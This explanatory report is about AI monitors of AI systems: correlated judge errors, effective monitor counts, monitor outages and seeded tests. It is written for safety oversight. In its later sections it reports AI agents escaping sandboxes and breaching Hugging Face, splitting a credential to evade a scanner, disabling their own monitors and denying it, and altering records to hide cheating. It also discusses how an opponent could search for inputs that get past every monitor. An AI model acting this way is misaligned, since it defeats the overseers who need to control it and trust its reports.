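The design works where engineers can define safe limits in measurable terms, such as a level, a speed or a distance. They can't do that for a misleading answer or a hidden flaw in a computer program. A simple rule can still limit some of what an AI does, for instance by blocking any payment above a fixed sum. Companies often use a second AI to check the rest.

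### How far AI models make the same mistakes

The evidence on AI monitoring AI comes mostly from tests of language models as judges, which mark or compare the outputs of other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Two of their datasets were public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, covering 71 and 349 models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities.

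These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't the share of one model's errors that the other would miss. They matter for a checker that works out its own answer and objects when it differs from the first model's, because such a checker misses an error only when it makes the same one. Suppose the checker also gets wrong half of the questions that the first model got wrong. If 60% of those wrong answers match, it misses 30% of the first model's errors. If it picked at random among three wrong answers on those questions, it would miss about 17%.

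Brand names are a poor guide to diversity among AI models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. ONR's concern about switches from two manufacturers that contain the same part seems to apply to AI too.

Similarity also makes a judge lenient. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, scored similarity as

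(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where the chance figure allows for each model's accuracy and different wrong answers count as disagreement. They then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large model in the Qwen family rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version.

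Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and doesn't establish why this happens. Whatever the cause, a buyer who replaces an AI monitor with a more accurate one may not reduce the errors it shares with the system it watches.

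### The effective number of monitors

Researchers often summarise this overlap as an effective number of monitors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of monitors and ρ is the average pairwise correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. Each monitor scores 1 when it errs and 0 when it doesn't, and v is the variance of that score. The average score of n monitors has variance v/n if their errors are independent, and (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) if their errors are correlated. The effective number is the number of independent monitors whose average score would have the same variance as that of the correlated monitors.

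Five monitors with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 have an effective number of 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more helps very little because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand of these monitors would count as just under two.

Three studies from 2026 applied the formula to panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better. One of its panels had five small open-weight models, each used with two kinds of prompt. Another had three leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5.

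| Panel | Number of judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models on safety data | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's study, all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Some of these errors were on sentences that people also disagree about. But even on the easy items, where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the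 correlation between judges from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different families helped in one study but not in another. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different families, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9.

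The three leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time on the ordinary comparisons, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On the safety data, each was right only about 71% of the time, and their majority vote did slightly worse, at 68%. Hossain and colleagues tested whether difficult items explained the correlation on the ordinary comparisons by adjusting for how hard the small models had found each item. The correlation hardly changed, but a separate set of items that only the strongest models find hard could still explain it.

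Leading and small models shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07. This allows a rough comparison of two possible second judges. The table assumes that the first judge is a leading model that gets 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong.

| Second judge | Its own error rate | Errors of the first judge that it catches | Correct decisions to which it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 31 | 31 |
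| A small model | 34% | 44 | about 300 |

The small model catches more of the errors than the leading model, although it is wrong four times as often. But only about one in eight of its objections is right, compared with one in two for the leading model. The choice between them depends on how much work it takes to investigate an objection.

### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number describes how much an average varies, but a safety argument usually depends on the chance that every monitor misses the same hazard. Both rows below describe five monitors that each miss 1% of hazards, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, so the effective number is 1.7 in each.

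| How the misses fall | Missed if any one monitor can raise the alarm | Missed if three of the five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| All five together, or one alone | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Three together, occasionally four | 0% | 1.7% |

In the second row, a majority vote is worse than a single monitor, while an alarm that any monitor can raise misses nothing. Treating the panel as 1.7 independent monitors gives a miss rate of about 0.05%, which is wrong in every cell. Hossain and colleagues warn that their effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. They also found that the right voting method depends on the pattern of shared error.

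The formula can also overstate the benefit of a second monitor when the two have different error rates. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes raw errors directly only if every monitor's errors have the same variance. At the tank, an operator who misses 1% of overfills and an alarm that misses 10% don't meet that condition. If the alarm misses everything the operator misses, the correlation between them is only 0.30, and the formula equates the pair to 1.5 monitors. Yet the alarm adds nothing, because its conditional miss rate is 100%.

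The correlation ρ is more useful when two monitors have the same low miss rate m, because c = m + ρ(1 − m) is then almost equal to ρ. But somebody still has to measure ρ on the relevant hazards. The judges in these studies got between 8% and 37% of ordinary questions wrong, and their correlation may be quite different on a hazard they miss once in 10,000 times.

### What a regulator would ask about the pair

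Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an AI auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls it, which technical components it shares with the system it audits, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A well-funded outside auditor therefore gets a 0 if its only evidence is the audited system's own account of what it did.

They observe that 2026 British guidance on AI in the public sector calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be. A regulator who wanted more could ask four things.

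- Which safety claims would fail if the monitor stayed silent?
- Do the two systems share a base model, training data, tools or a host computer, and do they read the same text?
- On cases where the watched system is known to have failed, how often did the monitor fail too?
- Could the watched system have changed or withheld the records that the monitor reads?

Adding more monitors can't remove a cause of failure that they all share. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta-factor model to AI auditors and calculate that a typical internal audit with a same-family AI would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is an illustration of the model, not a measurement, because it assumes that 90% of the misses are shared.

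*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, suggests treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign. Kohli's results support a milder rule. The nine judges were right 91% of the time when they all agreed and 63% when they didn't, so agreement was still evidence that they were right, but much weaker evidence than one would expect from nine votes.

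### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Besides monitoring, developers protect against dangerous AI through alignment, which means trying to train and design models that have no tendency to do harm. Several companies describe their combined measures as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions.

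In one example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion times. But if a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten, they fail together 1% of the time.

Dung and Mai compared these seven techniques.

- Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
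- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal patterns that go with a trait such as honesty, and alter them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
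- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

Among the failure conditions, "cost" means that developers may be unwilling to pay for the technique or accept lost performance. "Capability" covers very capable models and sudden jumps in ability. "Deception" means a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, and "collusion" means several AIs work together against the people overseeing them. "Spread" means emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely. "Judging" means checking a task is not much easier than doing it. "Transfer" means good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

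In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
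| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Three cells are less certain than they look. Dung and Mai say in their discussion that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion after all, and they count capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI.

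The three cheapest training methods, at the top of the table, share five conditions, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is risky. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the transfer problem. In the table, Scientist AI and representation engineering share no conditions. But cost differs from the other conditions, because a technique that nobody pays for never becomes a layer. If developers reject Scientist AI as too expensive, no second layer backs up representation engineering when deception or the transfer problem makes it fail. Dung and Mai add that Scientist AI needs new designs and training methods, and that nobody yet knows whether it can work together with the usual ones.

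A conceptual table like this serves the same purpose as a site's search for shared causes before it has any failure data. It can cast doubt on a claim of independence and identify which combinations deserve testing first, but it can't supply a conditional miss rate. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible, so two techniques with the same "yes" might fail on different occasions. Two techniques with no "yes" in common might also share a cause that isn't listed. The analysis is presented as exploratory and leaves out monitoring, so any overlap between an alignment technique and an AI monitor remains to be studied.

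### An opponent who looks for the gap

Unlike petrol rising towards a high-level switch, an intelligent opponent might search for the rare inputs on which every layer fails. The opponent could be a person trying to misuse an AI, or the watched AI itself if it has learned to hide what it does. This is a serious objection to everything measured so far, because miss rates from ordinary cases would be a poor guide to how the layers perform under attack.

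If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful inputs, and their misses are independent, 1 in 10,000 harmful inputs gets past both. An opponent who tries 10,000 such inputs on private copies of the monitors has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. If nobody notices and fixes the weakness, the opponent can keep using that input, and the joint miss rate in attacks becomes 100%, even though the measured rate of 0.01% was correct.

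The overlap between the two monitors' misses still determines how hard it is for an opponent to find an input that gets past both. If each monitor misses 1 input in 100 and the misses are independent, the opponent needs about 10,000 random tries on average. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, the opponent needs only about 200. Diversity helps even more against an opponent who can practise only on the live system, because almost every failed try raises an alarm. If the operators shut the opponent out at the first alarm, a single random try succeeds 1 time in 10,000 with independent monitors and 1 time in 200 with the overlapping pair.

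This reply depends on the operators keeping the monitors private and acting on alarms. It also assumes the opponent guesses at random. A skilled opponent learns from each failure and may need far fewer tries, especially if one trick works on both monitors. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a hidden instruction that hijacks an AI agent also tends to deceive a monitor from the same model family.

Using different kinds of layers makes it harder for an attacker to find a way past both. A payment limit stops a large transfer whatever reason the AI gives for it, and no wording will open a relief valve. A company can also test the pair by having people who know both monitors try to defeat them together. If they succeed in a week, the company knows the pair can be beaten in that time. A better opponent might succeed even where these testers fail, so a safety argument should never present the result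 as an ordinary miss rate.

### A model that became harder to monitor

Many companies monitor an AI by reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease". Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that a new design lets part of the reasoning happen outside natural language. OpenAI researchers replied that reports about the design had caused undue alarm and that the company had set limits on the design.

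OpenAI describes alignment as "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". It has added monitoring to every external use of Astra in which the model operates tools. In defence-in-depth terms, alignment is prevention and monitoring is detection, so the monitor is a further layer rather than a backup.

It is less clear whether the monitor is credited, meaning that the case for releasing Astra depends partly on it. "An additional layer" could mean this, or it could mean that Astra would be safe enough without the monitor. A regulator could settle the question by asking whether OpenAI would have given the same customers the same access without any monitoring. If not, the monitor is credited, and its miss rate has to come from tests on Astra, because results from GPT-5.6 Sol no longer apply.

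Both layers can depend on the model's chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that the chain of thought "has been an important part of how we develop models and understand their misalignment", and argues that OpenAI plays down how much monitorability it has lost. Whatever its size, this loss can weaken both the monitor and the developers' ability to notice a badly aligned model before release. If it doubled the rate of misbehaviour that reaches customers and tripled the share that the monitor misses, six times as much misbehaviour would get past both layers.

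## Taking an AI monitor out of service

An AI monitor is in service only while a hazard that reaches its input would lead to an alert in time for somebody to act. It goes out of service when it crashes, when somebody switches it off, or when one of several other failures prevents timely alerts while the program keeps running.

| Failure | What happens | What the status screen shows | What would reveal it |
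|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The program stops | Usually a fault | The screen itself |
| Timeout | The monitor takes too long, and the work goes ahead without a verdict | Running | A count of inputs with no verdict |
| Unread input | A log is too long or changes format, and the monitor reads only part of it | Running | Comparing the amount sent with the amount read |
| Refusal | The model declines to analyse dangerous text | Running | A separate result for "not judged" |
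| Drift | The work or the hazards change, and the monitor misses more | Running | Tests made from recent cases |
| Changed model version | The supplier puts a different model behind the same name | Running | Recording the version with each verdict |
| Unread alerts | Alerts go to an inbox that nobody checks | Running, with alerts | Timing the response to a test alert |

After drift or a change of model version, the site no longer has evidence of the monitor's miss rate, even if the monitor is no worse. A credited monitor should therefore count as out of service until it has passed its tests again.

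Timeouts, unread inputs and refusals put a monitor out of service for only some inputs. Suppose a monitor gives a verdict on 98% of the transcripts it receives and catches 90% of the hazards in those. If the other 2% contain 30% of all hazards, perhaps because those transcripts are unusually long or full of attack code, the monitor catches only 63% of hazards overall, although the status screen would still show that 98% of transcripts received a verdict.

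### Why a running process proves little

The software around a model can hide the model's failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs of systems where several language-model agents share a task. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A monitor built the same way could keep reporting "no concern" after its model had stopped.

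An agent can also keep working without achieving anything. In a simulated company described by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to ask a coworker where to find some code. It sent the question to the wrong person, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It would have passed any check that it was running and producing text.

Receiving the evidence isn't enough either. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model did this analysis, and it covered only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents do notice such evidence. (The count of content-filter failures came from a simple text search.)

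A monitoring channel includes the people who respond to its alerts. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the incident, when a security tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to a test whose agents were using a software server as a message board. The on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and the agents carried on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

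### Seeded test cases

A seeded test puts a known hazard into the monitor's ordinary input and checks that the right person responds. It exercises the whole channel, so it can reveal every failure in the table above.

1. Choose some easy cases and some like those the primary monitor has missed.
2. Feed them in where real inputs enter, at random times, with nothing to mark them as tests.
3. Time the human response, and count a late one as a miss.
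4. Tell the responder that it was a test before anyone acts on it.
5. Compare the results with those from when the monitor was known to work.

Easy cases are best for detecting that a monitor has stopped working. If a working monitor catches 90% of them, it will miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times, so three straight misses justify treating it as out of service. With harder cases, of which it catches 40%, it would take 14 straight misses to be as sure. A site that seeds one easy case an hour will detect a total failure within about three hours, while a site that seeds one a week will take about three weeks.

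Partial losses take longer to find. Suppose drift has cut the monitor's catch rate on easy cases from 90% to 70%, and the site investigates whenever the monitor misses at least 5 of 20 such cases. The site would detect the loss 76% of the time and would needlessly investigate a healthy monitor 4% of the time.

Testing the monitor on hard cases shows whether it still catches what the people working alongside it miss. The breast-screening software described earlier got better at detecting cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they missed. A new version of a monitor could also do as well as before on easy cases but miss difficult ones that the old version caught. The site should replace its test cases regularly, because if a developer tunes the monitor on them, the results will overstate how well it works.

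Replaying a recorded incident is a similar test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But the designers already knew what that incident looked like.

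A real incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Both results come from OpenAI, and other reports are less favourable. Fortune (2026) quotes Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident, who found AI analysis of the agents' behaviour "often missing key details, wrong". Flagging an incident is easier than describing it correctly, so a monitor that describes incidents badly may still flag them, but the person who receives the alert may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

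The Next Web reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch a two-month campaign, apparently by AI agents, on a public wiki. The monitor may have missed the activity, or it may never have received the records. Planting test cases in every kind of work the monitor is supposed to cover would show which.

### Four cases

Whether work may continue without an AI monitor depends on what people have come to rely on it for. The grounds set out earlier for leaving a backup out of service lead to different conclusions in four common cases.

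| Case | May work continue? | For how long? | With what substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI on trial whose alerts nobody uses | Yes | No limit | None |
| An advisory AI beside unchanged staffing | Yes, if staff alone still meet the requirement | No limit if they do, otherwise a few days at an accepted risk | Extra checks for what the AI usually catches |
| An AI that replaced a human check | Only if somebody restores the check or holds the cases | As long as the restored check keeps up or the cases can wait | The human check |
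| An AI watching an agent that can act on outside systems | No, unless the agent loses that access or a person approves each outside action | Until the next safe stopping point | Blocked access, or human approval |

In the trial, the AI's alerts go to a file, and no safety claim depends on them. The site should make sure that staff can't see the alerts, because if they have been glancing at them, the AI is already acting as an advisory monitor. The site should also mark the time out of service in the trial's records, or the AI will appear to have missed hazards for which it received no data.

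### What a day without an advisory AI costs

Take again the laboratory whose staff miss 20% of hazards and whose AI misses 60% of those. Switching the AI off raises the misses from 12% to 20%. At 1,000 hazards a year the extra cost is

(1,000 / 365) × (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.22 misses a day

or about one extra miss every four and a half days. If 1 miss in 100 injures somebody, a day without the AI adds about 1 chance in 460 of an injury.

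If the safety argument allows up to 20% of hazards to be missed, as it may have done before the site bought the AI, staff can meet that limit alone and the AI can stay off indefinitely. If the site now claims that no more than 12% are missed, it can't meet that claim with the AI off, so somebody has to accept the added risk and limit how long the AI stays off. A site willing to accept one extra missed hazard per outage could allow four days.

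This calculation assumes that staff still miss only 20% of hazards. The number of staff hasn't changed, but they may have become complacent. If they now missed 25%, to take a hypothetical figure, switching the AI off would let 25% of hazards through, which is more than before the site installed it.

How much the outage adds depends on whether the AI was catching the hazards that staff had begun to miss.

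| Staff alone miss | The AI catches, of the extra 5% | Joint miss rate with the AI on | With the AI off | Extra misses per day off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | | 12% | 20% | 0.22 |
| 25% | All | 12% | 25% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 40% | 15% | 25% | 0.27 |
| 25% | None | 17% | 25% | 0.22 |

The problem in the second row is the hardest to spot because the site's results are exactly as good as in the first row while the AI is running. The loss appears only when the AI is taken out of service. The outage limit for one extra miss falls from four days to two.

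Drills with the AI silent can measure the share of hazards that staff now miss, but detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 420 staged hazards, even if the site knows the original rate exactly and accepts a one-in-five chance of overlooking the change. Most sites can't stage that many. They should plan outages as if staff have come to rely somewhat on the AI, which here means using the two-day limit.

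Installing the AI is still reasonable, because even in the last row it would have to be out of service for more than a third of the year before the average miss rate rose above the original 20%.

The substitute should target the hazards the AI was catching. If most of the useful alerts in its log concerned unlabelled containers, an extra round to check labels will do more than a general request for vigilance. The timing of planned work matters too. The tired night-shift researcher in Radpour's example misses 50% of hazards. If the AI again misses 60% of those, switching it off raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points at night, compared with 8 by day, so an outage adds two and a half times as much risk per hazard at night.

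### When the AI has replaced a person

If an AI replaced a second human checker, switching it off can also raise misses from 12% to 20%. But this site never accepted a 20% miss rate. Without the AI, it has only one of the two checks its safety argument required.

The obvious substitute for an AI monitor is the person it replaced, but that person may be hard to bring back. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support cut readings by 44%. After a cut of that size, returning to two radiologists for every woman would require nearly 80% more readings than the AI-supported programme carries out. A programme that has let those radiologists go can't replace them at short notice, so it should arrange cover, for example with a neighbouring programme, before it removes the human check.

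Holding the cases is often simpler. A mammogram can wait a few days, and the AI can work through the queue once it is back in service. The outage limit is then the longest delay that the programme will accept for a result. Swimmers need continuous monitoring, so a pool that had cut its lifeguards from two to one when it installed underwater cameras would have to call in the second lifeguard at once or close if the cameras failed.

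### When the AI watches an agent

An AI agent with access to outside systems can send messages, change databases or make payments. Its operator can remove the hazard by pausing the agent, an option that a lifeguard lacks. Running the agent without its monitor is therefore harder to justify than continuing without a monitor in the other cases.

Harm can occur during even a short gap in monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work by itself for long periods, that was told to post results only on the company's chat application. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post results on a public website. The model followed those instead, and within an hour it had found a weakness in its sandbox that let it publish there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already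 seen the method and built on it in their own entries.

While the monitor is off, a person can approve each outside action if there are only a few. Someone who can judge one action a minute can't keep up with an agent that takes ten a minute. Approving actions one at a time also fails when the danger comes from the sequence. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it later, so the scanner never processed it whole.

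An agent paused halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable, so the operator should define safe stopping points in advance. Wang and colleagues warn that restarting an agent from a saved state can make it repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. After an unmonitored gap, somebody should therefore read the record of what the agent did before letting it continue.

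### OpenAI's pause, and its plan to monitor every agent with tools

OpenAI paused a model in this position. Its account of 20 July 2026 concerns the same long-running model, which had earlier disproved a conjecture in geometry. Staff were using it in a limited, monitored trial when they noticed behaviour that the company's tests had not predicted. Existing controls checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that added up to something nobody would have approved.

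1. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.
2. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer jobs.
3. It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user.
4. It reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards.
5. It restored limited access and kept adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

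The work needed a kind of monitor that did not exist yet, so this was not an outage in which an existing monitor had broken down. The response still fits the fourth case, because OpenAI removed the hazard by stopping the work and made the return to service depend on a test instead of a date.

In a modest test, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. One of those misses was a command to end every process that the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, so the outcome is little evidence of how bad the next miss might be. OpenAI also notes that the reruns did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. At the time of writing, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

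According to the August technical report, OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding and less on research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in research evaluations. Such evaluations had in effect been running with a monitor permanently out of service, although nobody had authorised an outage.

In August OpenAI set itself the goal of monitoring all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same month, links the work on safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence of the unreleased Astra model's hacking ability. By the end of October, The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports, monitoring covered three groups of work:

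- every evaluation, and every training run that uses rewards, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra
- all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- most work with models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking

"Most" means that some work is not monitored. In each such case, OpenAI should be able to state why the work may go ahead without the monitor, as it would if a monitor had failed.

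### Who may switch the monitor off

The earlier conditions for authorising an outage may rule out the engineer who maintains the AI monitor, because they may know how to restart it but not which jobs depend on it. The conditions also rule out anyone with a deadline. OpenAI's July design lets the user decide whether a paused session was a false alarm. This is convenient for minor alerts, but the user wants the job finished, so a severe alert needs someone else's agreement.

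A monitored system should not be able to switch off its own monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents did so in October during internal coding jobs, and that one of them then denied it. OpenAI said it did not yet know whether the agents had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. In either case, keeping the monitor's code and settings where the agent can't change them would have helped.

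The August report describes OpenAI's plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration. If the responding teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a call.

That limit applies to an alert from a working monitor, but it would suit a silent monitor equally well. If nobody can show within 30 minutes that the monitor is working, the agent should be paused. Thirty minutes is not especially cautious, given that the long-running model needed only an hour to escape a sandbox.

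A monitor that stops, or gives no verdict on something, has to report it, because an unannounced gap is an unrevealed failure. In the advisory example, if a weekly test reliably finds a dead monitor, a silent failure will last three and a half days on average and cause about 0.8 extra misses. An announced failure causes almost none if somebody restarts the monitor within the hour.

The simplest way to report gaps in monitoring is to give the monitor three possible results, "concern", "no concern" and "not judged", and to have the surrounding software record "not judged" whenever no verdict arrives. Refusals need particular attention because a model may be most likely to refuse the text that most needs checking. The software should also raise an alarm when verdicts stop arriving, so that nobody mistakes missing verdicts for "no concern".

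A laboratory could write all this down in the form of a nuclear plant's technical specifications, described earlier. The numbers used to set an AI monitor's limits will often be rough, but the NRC's guide allows that a qualitative analysis is sometimes good enough. A rule for a laboratory that uses one AI monitor both to advise staff and to watch agents might read as follows.

- The monitor is out of service if it gives no verdict for five minutes or misses three easy seeded cases in a row.
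- The duty engineer then pauses every agent that can act on outside systems.
- Staff may continue without the AI's advice for two days, with an extra round of checks.
- Only the head of safety may extend the two days, in writing and with a new end time.
- Normal work resumes when the monitor has caught a fresh set of seeded cases and somebody has reviewed the records from the gap.

### If the monitored system can tell that the monitor is off

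Limits on how long a monitor can be out of service assume that the outage doesn't make the hazard more frequent. This is a safe assumption for a petrol tank, because a broken alarm doesn't make the petrol rise faster. But an AI agent might behave differently when it isn't monitored, and the hazard would then become more frequent while protection is weakest.

Suppose an agent attempts one forbidden action a day and its monitor catches 90% of them. Over 100 days, with the monitor off for one, about 11 forbidden actions get through. If the agent instead makes 50 attempts on the day without a monitor, about 60 get through. A risk calculation based on the agent's monitored behaviour would leave out nearly all of the added risk.

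OpenAI's reports give some reason for concern. The model that split the credential wrote openly that it was doing so to get round the scanner. The August report also found that models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that automated graders wouldn't notice cheating. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the records its monitors read, and it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. These examples show models working around controls that were in place. Whether a model would wait for a monitor to be taken out of service needs a separate test.

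An operator can run that test by making the monitor appear to be off while a hidden one keeps recording. If the agent makes no forbidden attempts in 3,000 such sessions, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the same 3/n rule. The result holds only if the agent hasn't recognised the test.

Some of the usual outage procedure also has to change. Everyone who relies on the monitor still needs to know that it is off, but an agent with access to the workplace chat may see a notice posted there. Secrecy won't last long anyway, because an agent whose sessions the monitor normally interrupts could notice that the interruptions have stopped. If the agent's activity is still recorded during the outage, somewhere the agent can't reach, people can find out afterwards what it did, but they can't use the record to reverse a payment or retract a published file.

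So an operator who can't rule out such behaviour can't soundly calculate how many unmonitored hours are acceptable. The operator should stop the agent, or cut off its access to outside systems, until the monitor has been restored and has passed its tests.
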